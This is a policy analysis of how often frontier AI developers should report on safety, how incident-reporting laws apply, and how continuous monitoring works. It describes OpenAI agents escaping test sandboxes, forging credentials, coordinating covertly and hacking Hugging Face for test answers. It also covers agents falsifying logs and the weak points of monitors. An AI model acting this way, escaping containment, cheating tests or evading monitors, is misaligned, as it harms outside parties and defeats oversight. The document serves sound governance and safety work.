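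METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has tried something close to this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, regardless of what each company was launching. A shared window also makes companies easier to compare. If each reports at its own launch, one company's results may be five months older than another's.

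The main argument for release gates, which require a developer to finish its safety report before launching a model, is that the report comes before the risk from release. This matters most when a company lets anyone download a model's weights, because it can't take them back if a report a month later reveals a problem. Release gates also give executives a strong reason to put enough people on the safety team, since an unfinished report delays the launch, while a late quarterly report doesn't delay anything.

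Greenblatt accepts that under his proposal a model can start causing risk before any duty applies to it. One way to avoid that is to require developers to meet the duty before internal use begins. He opposes this for now because it would make the rush worse, and because training and internal use blend into each other, which makes it hard to say when the duty should take effect. He also expects companies to fight any rule that makes them describe unannounced products.

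The two positions conflict less if the pre-release check and the quarterly report cover different things. Before a release, a developer could confirm only that it has run the tests for dangerous abilities, that the results are below its limits, and that the filters are on. Its quarterly report could contain the longer argument that those limits are adequate, and would also cover internal models. The rush before a release would then affect the checks, which are the easiest part to do quickly. But the checks protect the public only if the limits are sound, so a developer entering a new area of risk would still need to make the longer argument before release.

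### Old evidence about new models

A company that reports on fixed dates can end up using tests of an older model as evidence about a newer one. If it tests a model in January, the public may rely on the results in March, when staff may already be working with a successor. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic explicitly argued that its low estimate of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

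This can be reasonable if progress is gradual and the developer keeps a safety buffer, meaning its safeguards are good enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one it tested. Greenblatt suggests the safeguards should suffice for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six.

How large the buffer must be depends on the age of the evidence and the speed of progress. If a measured capability doubles every *D* months and the evidence is *a* months old, the current level is 2^(*a*/*D*) times the reported one. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month-old report gives half the current level.

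The age of the evidence includes the time it takes to write the report. Anthropic published its August report 30 days after the end of the period it covered. With a one-month delay, the evidence behind a quarterly report is four months old just before the next one appears, and the evidence behind a six-monthly report is seven months old. The table gives the true level just before the next report as a multiple of the last reported level.

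| Capability doubles every | Quarterly reports | Six-monthly reports |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11.3 times |

Suppose a developer measures capability by how long a person would need for the tasks its model can complete. Its current model can complete 10-hour tasks, and its safeguards are adequate up to 18 hours. If task length doubles every four months, a new model will pass that limit after about 3.4 months. If the next quarterly report comes out at four months, a month after the quarter ends, the limit will be passed roughly two and a half weeks before it. The developer could close that gap by making its safeguards adequate up to 20 hours or by reporting a little more often. If the doubling time fell to two months, a developer with 20-hour safeguards would need to extend them to 40 hours or report every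 month.

Real progress is less regular. A new training method may produce a jump too large for a buffer sized for average growth. The calculation also requires a measure that can meaningfully double. A model that scores 60% on an exam can't double its score, but it can still become much more dangerous.

### How Anthropic's August report aged

The best recent test of a scheduled report concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up the work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR then spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining the company's internal data. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, read the private version of the report and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not try the unreleased models itself.

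METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

The exact number is uncertain. METR's main public calculation uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff did not all agree, and they said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted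 most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

The August report had partly gone out of date by November, but it had also understated the acceleration on the day Anthropic published it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers needed access to the private version, not a later edition, to see the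 understatement.

Despite the understatement, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and its argument had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration. Six months later METR estimated that acceleration at about double. A dynamic safety case would have helped little in February, because its indicators can only show that an existing claim has become false, and Anthropic had left this possibility out of its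 argument.

Outside review takes time, though. METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the end of the period that the August report covered. For most of that time, the public had only Anthropic's own wording.

Anthropic did publish newer figures when it released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the assessment, reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the card for a Haiku model reported about 1.7 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) This is a point in favour of release reports, since a company that launches models often also updates the public often.

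However, Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. If he's right, reports tied only to releases would have left out the most important evidence.

The acceleration also weakens the case for quarterly reports. Greenblatt said his proposal assumed fairly slow progress and that reports would need to be more frequent if AI sped up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If progress doubles in speed, the doubling time halves, and a developer that reports quarterly with a twofold buffer will need a fourfold one. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, so the change may be smaller for abilities that are harder to score, including some of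 the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's safety policy deals with the delay in another way, by letting a forecast trigger a duty. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions of the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe *or expect* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI and not from extra computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If the threshold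 had required observed progress, Anthropic could have waited for better data while its models continued to improve.

### Different speeds for different findings

No single interval suits a report that covers both a model's hacking skills and the duties of a board committee. Brundage and colleagues would therefore review governance only once or twice a year but monitor live behaviour automatically. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

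*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* compares how fast findings go out of date with the cost of updating them. It covers auditors who report to a company's board, but an outside auditor would face similar costs.

| What the auditor examines | How fast findings age | Cost and disruption | How often to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Fast | High: needs scarce specialists and can hold up releases | Up to quarterly for the highest risks |
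| Surrounding systems: access controls, logging, response to incidents | Moderately fast | Medium: ordinary IT auditors can do much of it | Yearly if stable, more often if fast-moving |
| Governance: who decides, who can object | Slowly | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Yearly |

The findings that go out of date fastest are also the hardest to update. The paper puts the typical gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's abilities would miss two or three generations. Yet formal audits often take several weeks, and even high-risk industries rarely conduct them every quarter. If reviews come too often, the engineers who maintain the safeguards develop what the paper calls "assurance fatigue".

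A rapid review of one urgent question is cheaper, but it still takes six to eight weeks. An auditor who started one on the day of a release would finish it 38% to 51% of the way to the next release. The findings would come in time to correct a problem while people are still using the product, but too late to inform the decision to launch, so the developer has to rely on its own tests for that decision.

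A governance finding can be up to date and still miss the danger, so low cost alone is not a good reason to audit governance more often. The paper gives the example of Equifax, the American credit agency that had a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, and a monthly check would have found the policies in order each time. But the company had not fixed known security flaws, and attackers exploited them.

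A company can also revise its audit plan more often than it carries out audits. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor following a yearly plan drawn up that summer could have spent the winter on the wrong risks. The standards for internal auditors require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. A quarterly review of priorities takes far less engineering time than a quarterly audit because most engineers don't need to take part.

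### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For example, a certificate might cover one version of a model with a named set of tools, with filters on for all users and no more than 50 people using it internally. If the developer added a tool that can send emails, the certificate would lapse until someone had assessed the model with that tool.

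A certificate valid for a year stays in force even if the system undergoes a major change in the second month, and it expires on schedule even if the system hasn't changed. A certificate that lapses when the conditions it was based on change avoids both problems, provided that someone checks those conditions. Software could compare the current settings with the certified ones every hour. Checking for newly discovered jailbreaks is harder to automate, so a certificate probably still needs an expiry date as a backstop.

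Developers adjust their systems constantly, and a certificate that lapsed at every adjustment would never be in force. But there is no agreed rule for deciding which changes are material. California leaves the test to each developer's own framework. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the test is whether a change has "materially undermined" the company's safety argument.

A rule could base the trigger for a new report on inputs, such as the amount of computing used for further training. Part of Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case allowed further training using a little over 10% of the computing used in the original training run. An auditor can check a figure like that against company records. But a developer can make a model much more dangerous with a small amount of well-chosen training, or by adding a new tool without further training.

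Test results are closer to what matters, but they are less exact. Anthropic's acceleration threshold was a factor of two. One of its own indicators gave 1.97, and reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the precise threshold did not settle whether the company had crossed it. An overseer could set the trigger well below the level that worries it, at 1.5 for example, and accept some false alarms. Each false alarm would require the company to do a reassessment, so companies will argue for a higher trigger.

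A material change is best defined as one that could make a claim in the safety case false. This definition covers changes to training and tools as well as new jailbreaks, and it lets the developer ignore changes that affect none of its claims. It is also somewhat circular, since a developer may have to redo much of the assessment to find out whether it needs to redo it. Dynamic safety cases help only for claims that have a good indicator, because a simple weekly check of that indicator can show whether a more demanding test is worth repeating.

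If a developer has to withdraw its product when its safety report lapses, it will look for reasons to call every change minor, however the rules define a major one. An overseer could weaken that incentive by suspending only the affected claim and allowing a fixed time for reassessment, while reserving immediate restrictions for the most dangerous abilities. The developer would then lose less by admitting that something had changed.

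It would also help if someone outside the developer's ordinary management could call for the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is such a body, can request an external review of the company's risk report. The Trust had not requested one for the August edition when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time.

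## Can incident reports cover the time between scheduled reports?

Incident reports can cover some of the time between scheduled reports, but only for events that the developer notices and that fit a legal definition. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first warning signs to work out what its models were doing, and California officials then said the accident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

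### Definitions, clocks and deadlines

A duty to report incidents must specify which events it covers, what starts the reporting period, when the report is due, and what rules apply to follow-up reports. Someone also has to investigate the incident, or the report will only record that something went wrong.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". According to DLA Piper (2025), this means an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

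- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that signed it and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents they must report. Article 73 sets separate deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

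| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
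| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

When a reporting period begins can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a hospital finds an intruder in its network on 1 March, and a developer realises on 20 March that the intruder was its own model. Under the Code, the developer's five days begin on 20 March, so a report on 25 March is on time even though the hospital has known about the attack for more than three weeks.

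Follow-up rules vary too. California allows but doesn't require developers to amend a report if they learn more. Under the Code, a developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

California's reporting form requires only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Developers don't have to report when they detected the problem, so the state can't measure how long it went unnoticed. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but the reporting section does not require anyone to find the cause. The Code requires the company to analyse the root cause itself, so none of these rules guarantees an independent investigation.

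### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. It relied on isolated test environments to keep them off the internet, but the models got out. Many copies, working as agents, left messages for one another on a shared internal system and pooled what they found. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

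OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents exchange messages and reach the internet despite restrictions | One internal team sees some of this |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the shared system, and OpenAI rebuilds it | The security team knows about the outage, but its leaders don't know about the message board |
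| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and announces it | Hugging Face, the police and the public, but not whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | Everyone |

Hugging Face found the break-in to its systems before OpenAI, which had developed the model responsible. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, and that it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI learned of its own role partly by luck. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get some credentials revoked and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

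A shorter reporting deadline would have made almost no difference in this case. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident a day after it made the connection, well within California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines. But it took nine days to notice that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and it didn't understand what was going on until about 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

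A duty to report near misses might have helped much more. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of the team seeing the agents online in late May, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. Although the report alone wouldn't have stopped anything, someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and the people who handled the July outage would then have been more likely to know its cause.

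### Why California did not require a report

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. That position is easy to understand given the statutory definition and the facts.

| A critical safety incident is... | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
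| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Agents took limited private data and some credentials |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

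In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the last category might apply but probably didn't. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was designed to measure hacking on a set task rather than to elicit an escape. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because an intrusion that does limited harm is far less serious than 50 deaths.

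The facts OpenAI published in August strengthen the case for reporting. Its agents had forged administrator credentials on one of the company's own systems, which is hard to call anything but deception. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The state's reading is still defensible, but it depends heavily on one vague phrase.

The definition is also circular. A developer often needs a full investigation to tell whether a model was being deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has gone up. As Arnold and Llerena argue, the purpose of an incident report is to produce that information, so a law shouldn't require the developer to have it before any report is due.

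The legislature left this gap deliberately. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed some incident categories to events that result in harm, partly to address opponents' concerns. Those concerns were reasonable, since a vague duty to report "loss of control" could cover thousands of trivial episodes in which a model fails to follow an instruction. But under the narrower wording, the state will learn about many failures only after someone has been hurt.

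California is seeking to hold OpenAI liable for the hack even though, on the state's own reading, the company never had to report it. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

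OpenAI has asked California to broaden SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This rule would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not the warning signs in May, when the agents were getting round OpenAI's own controls and hadn't yet reached anyone else's confidential data.

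Proposals elsewhere have similar gaps. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) borrows from nuclear power and aviation but covers only models already in use. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a week after Hugging Face's announcement and cited the incident as an example of the danger, but the bill's reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The models escaped during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't have required a report either.

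### What the EU learned

OpenAI notified the European AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this exemption probably covers the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not qualify. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unsettled how the Act applies when a test that was supposed to be contained affects real systems.

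Once a model has attacked an outside company, it seems odd to treat the episode as purely internal testing. The attack affected the people at Hugging Face in the same way whether or not OpenAI had put the model on sale. But a company can't be sure that a court will agree, and the Act would work better if it said explicitly that such an attack is not purely internal testing.

Two other incidents became known without a formal report to the AI Office. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German website that they had permission to read but not to edit, and posted about 18,000 messages there. Other agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed that incident in September, about four months after it happened, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless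 tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

Press accounts seem to conflict on whether OpenAI reported the takeover of the German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the website takeover, so the spokesperson was probably referring to the report on Hugging Face.

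Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" quite narrowly. That reading may well be legally correct, because posting messages on a website is hardly serious harm to property. But in the takeover, as in the Hugging Face incident, agents got round restrictions and used someone else's system to exchange notes. If the AI Office had heard about the takeover in May, it could have asked OpenAI what had changed in training.

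A short first notice of an incident is much more useful when the regulator can demand the rest, and the EU has stronger tools for following up than California's emergency office does. After an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. It sent both companies requests for information on their security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

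### What no reports can mean

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't reward developers for looking for incidents. Suppose that agents escape their test environments ten times in a year at each of two developers. One developer monitors closely and finds eight escapes, while the other finds one. If both report everything they find, the careful developer looks eight times as dangerous, does eight times the paperwork, and faces eight possible investigations instead of one.

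From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A short list could mean that frontier AI was safe that year, that developers missed incidents, or that the incidents they found fell below the reporting threshold. Readers won't be able to tell which, because the law doesn't require the summary to include how thoroughly anyone looked for incidents.

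Outsiders can correct this only partly. California lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on 16 July. But it did not know whose model had attacked it, so the state would not have known which developer to question.

### Aviation's near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends changes at each of these weak points. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. To support them, developers would have to preserve specified data, and agents would have to be easier to trace to whoever runs them. Developers would then plan fixes, governments would check that the fixes were made, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry. Governments would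 also pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting early and candidly.

Commercial aviation has done several of these things for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

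The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to deal with this problem. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential accounts of near misses and mistakes, and analysts remove the names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could take away their licences. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

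The OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May was in a similar position to the United crew, but aviation's method will be harder to copy than it looks. A report about a confused approach to a busy airport could have come from any of the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the US. There are only a few frontier developers, so anyone who reads the news could identify the company behind a report about agents that set up a message board in a software store. Regulators could still keep such reports confidential, but they couldn't share much of the detail anonymously.

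The volume of reports could also be a problem. Models often try to cheat on difficult tests, and an AI company might record more minor misbehaviour in a week than American aviation does in a year. If every attempt counted as a near miss, there would be too many reports for anyone to read.

Aviation also keeps accident investigation separate from confidential reporting. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not write the rules for airlines or fine them. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a similar board for AI, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Such a board would have more freedom than investigators who need the company's permission, as METR and Redwood Research did when they examined OpenAI's incident.

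### Medicine's urgent and periodic reports

Drug regulation handles the problem of volume well. After the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, the manufacturer must report a side effect within 15 days if it is serious and unexpected (not already mentioned on the drug's label). Other side effects go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years and then yearly. The EU's schedule is similar, with reviews every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that.

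For AI, the safety case could define which events are expected, as the label does for a drug. If the developer claims in the case that agents cannot reach the internet from a test environment, and an agent does, the developer should report it within days even if nobody was harmed. If the developer has already acknowledged in the case that agents will sometimes search for hidden answers inside the test, it can count those attempts and report the total in its next quarterly summary. The number of urgent reports would stay manageable, and each one would show that part of the safety case was wrong. A developer could abuse this by writing a case so vague that every event counts as expected, but a reviewer can spot a vague case more easily than a missing incident.

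Drug companies must also report during clinical trials, before a product goes on sale. The deadline is seven days for an unexpected reaction that kills someone or threatens their life, and 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions. Drug rules therefore offer little support for exempting AI models just because a developer is still testing them. Clinical trials put volunteers at risk in a way that well-contained software tests don't, but that difference no longer supports an exemption once a model escapes containment.

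Incident reporting has worked less well in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Much of this is because doctors are busy and have little reason to fill in a form, so the figure doesn't apply directly to an AI company that logs everything its agents do. But even a large, long-established and well-designed reporting system can receive reports of only a small fraction of incidents.

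Periodic drug reports partly make up for this by including estimates of how many people took the drug, which help regulators judge how common a side effect is. An AI developer could likewise report how many agent runs it had checked, so that a regulator could interpret a report of zero incidents. If the developer examined 3,000 randomly chosen runs and found no escapes, the regulator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000, provided that the checks would catch an escape. If the developer examined only 30 and found none, the regulator could be equally confident only that the rate was below about one in ten.

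### Should a company that reports pay less?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the standard economic argument for leniency in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a company breaks a safety rule that carries a $100 million fine, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. The expected cost of keeping quiet is $10 million, so the company will report itself if the regulator lowers the fine to $9.9 million for companies that do.

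Breaking the rule still costs the company almost as much as before, so it has nearly as much reason to obey. But the regulator no longer has to spend money investigating companies that report their own violations, and it learns of those violations while there may still be time to limit the damage.

Real companies worry about more than fines. Suppose lawsuits and lost business would also cost this company $30 million if the incident became public, no matter how the news came out.

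| Chance of getting caught | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting, with no fine at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13 million | $30 million |
| 25% | $32.5 million | $30 million |
| 90% | $117 million | $30 million |

At a 10% chance of detection, the company stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. The regulator could change the company's decision only by improving detection or keeping the report confidential enough to reduce the $30 million.

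This may help explain which incidents companies disclose. OpenAI had strong reasons to admit its role in the Hugging Face incident because a capable victim was already investigating. When agents reach the internet but harm nobody, there is no victim to investigate, and the company's chance of getting caught may be close to zero. A safe harbour is therefore most needed for near misses, and it also has the fewest drawbacks there because there is usually nobody to compensate.

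One objection to safe harbours is that they shield negligence. Suppose $6 million of extra security would have prevented the violation. A company facing an expected cost of $10 million will buy it, but if filing a report lets the company escape the whole penalty, it may skip the security. The temptation is real. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said tightening its safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

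Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports reducing the penalty for a company that reports, however, not waiving it. In their model, the company still pays about what it could have expected to pay if it had kept quiet. A regulator could also promise not to use the report as evidence while staying free to penalise poor security that it can prove by other means. Kolt and colleagues would combine safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would discourage companies from claiming protection with a misleading account. Hugging Face should still be able to sue under any of these arrangements.

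The argument assumes the company knows it has something to report. A discount cannot lead a company to report a violation it has not noticed, and a small discount gives it little reason to look for one.

The FAA has dealt with part of this problem. It waives penalties for pilots who report to the confidential system, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Pilots must also file within ten days of when they became aware of the violation, or *should have*. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer whose staff had seen agents on the internet in late May would have lost its protection by mid-June unless someone had passed the warning on.

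## What does continuous monitoring of an AI developer involve?

A developer can report only the incidents it notices. Continuous monitoring is meant to detect more of them and to let someone outside the company see the evidence sooner.

Most current work concerns internal agents, the ones that a developer's own staff use. These agents may operate under fewer restrictions than public products, and some can access model weights or the developer's safety tests.

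### How a warning gets out of the company

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training program is slow. The agent finds the cause, but on the way it copies a file of passwords that it didn't need. An outsider will learn the full story only if five steps all work:

1. The company's software saves a transcript of the job, including the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran.
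2. A monitor, often another AI model, checks the transcript and flags it as suspicious.
3. Filters throw out apparent false alarms, and a member of staff reads what remains.
4. The company passes something on, which could be the transcript, a summary or just a number.
5. The outsider asks for more detail and gets it.

Logs can be incomplete or inaccurate. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' working environments had restarted or stopped early. Charnock and colleagues report that agents had also falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

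Monitors also have to cover the most dangerous activity, and overall coverage can be high even if they don't. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that check agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

A monitor catches more when it has access to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In METR's tests, adding the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. This advantage may shrink, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it does write.

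A common objection to monitoring is that nobody will read the flags. Suppose a company's agents complete a million jobs a week, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 80 of the harmful jobs and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. If each flag takes five minutes to read, reading them all would take 21 people working full time, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be for harmful jobs.

A second filter makes the work manageable. If it discards 98% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, 272 flags remain, and one person can read them in about three days. But the roughly 9,800 discarded flags include eight harmful jobs that the monitor had caught. An evaluator who wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by random sampling would have to read about 3,000 of the discarded flags.

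It is much quicker to run staged harmful jobs through the live system and count how many reach a person. Outsiders could be especially useful here, because developers may not have tested the later steps thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring. Anthropic also sometimes changed its filters without measuring how many real problems the new ones would miss. Unread flags are a good reason to test the whole process, from the log to the human reader, instead of the monitor alone.

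Much monitoring happens after an agent has acted, so even a perfect review can come too late. A reviewer who reads on Monday about the copied passwords can change them, but can't undo whatever the agent did with them on Friday.

### Summaries, automated feeds and people on site

An outsider can get this information from the developer's own reports, from an automated feed, or by working inside the company. The copying of the passwords would look quite different to the outsider in each case.

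| Form of monitoring | What an outsider might learn about the passwords |
|---|---|
| The developer monitors itself and reports the results | The weekly total of serious flags rose by one, if the company counted this as serious |
| Software sends data to an outside body | An alert arrived within minutes, if the feed has a category for it |
| Evaluators work inside the company | The full transcript, the engineer's explanation, and whether other agents can reach the same file |

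Self-monitoring is the cheapest to set up, and the developer doesn't have to share secrets with outsiders. Its weakness is that the developer decides what to count. As with incident reports, a high total may only mean that the developer looks harder for problems, so a regulator would also need to know what share of jobs the monitors covered, how many staged attacks they caught and how long staff took to respond.

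An internal audit team can make such figures more trustworthy, since it reports to the board rather than to the managers who run the monitoring. The board must choose between in-house auditors and an outside firm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* points out that in-house auditors reduce the risk of leaks but raise more doubts about independence.

With an automated feed, the developer no longer decides each week what to send. But if the feed compares a model's settings with an approved baseline, people must still agree on the baseline and make sure the feed is connected to the real system.

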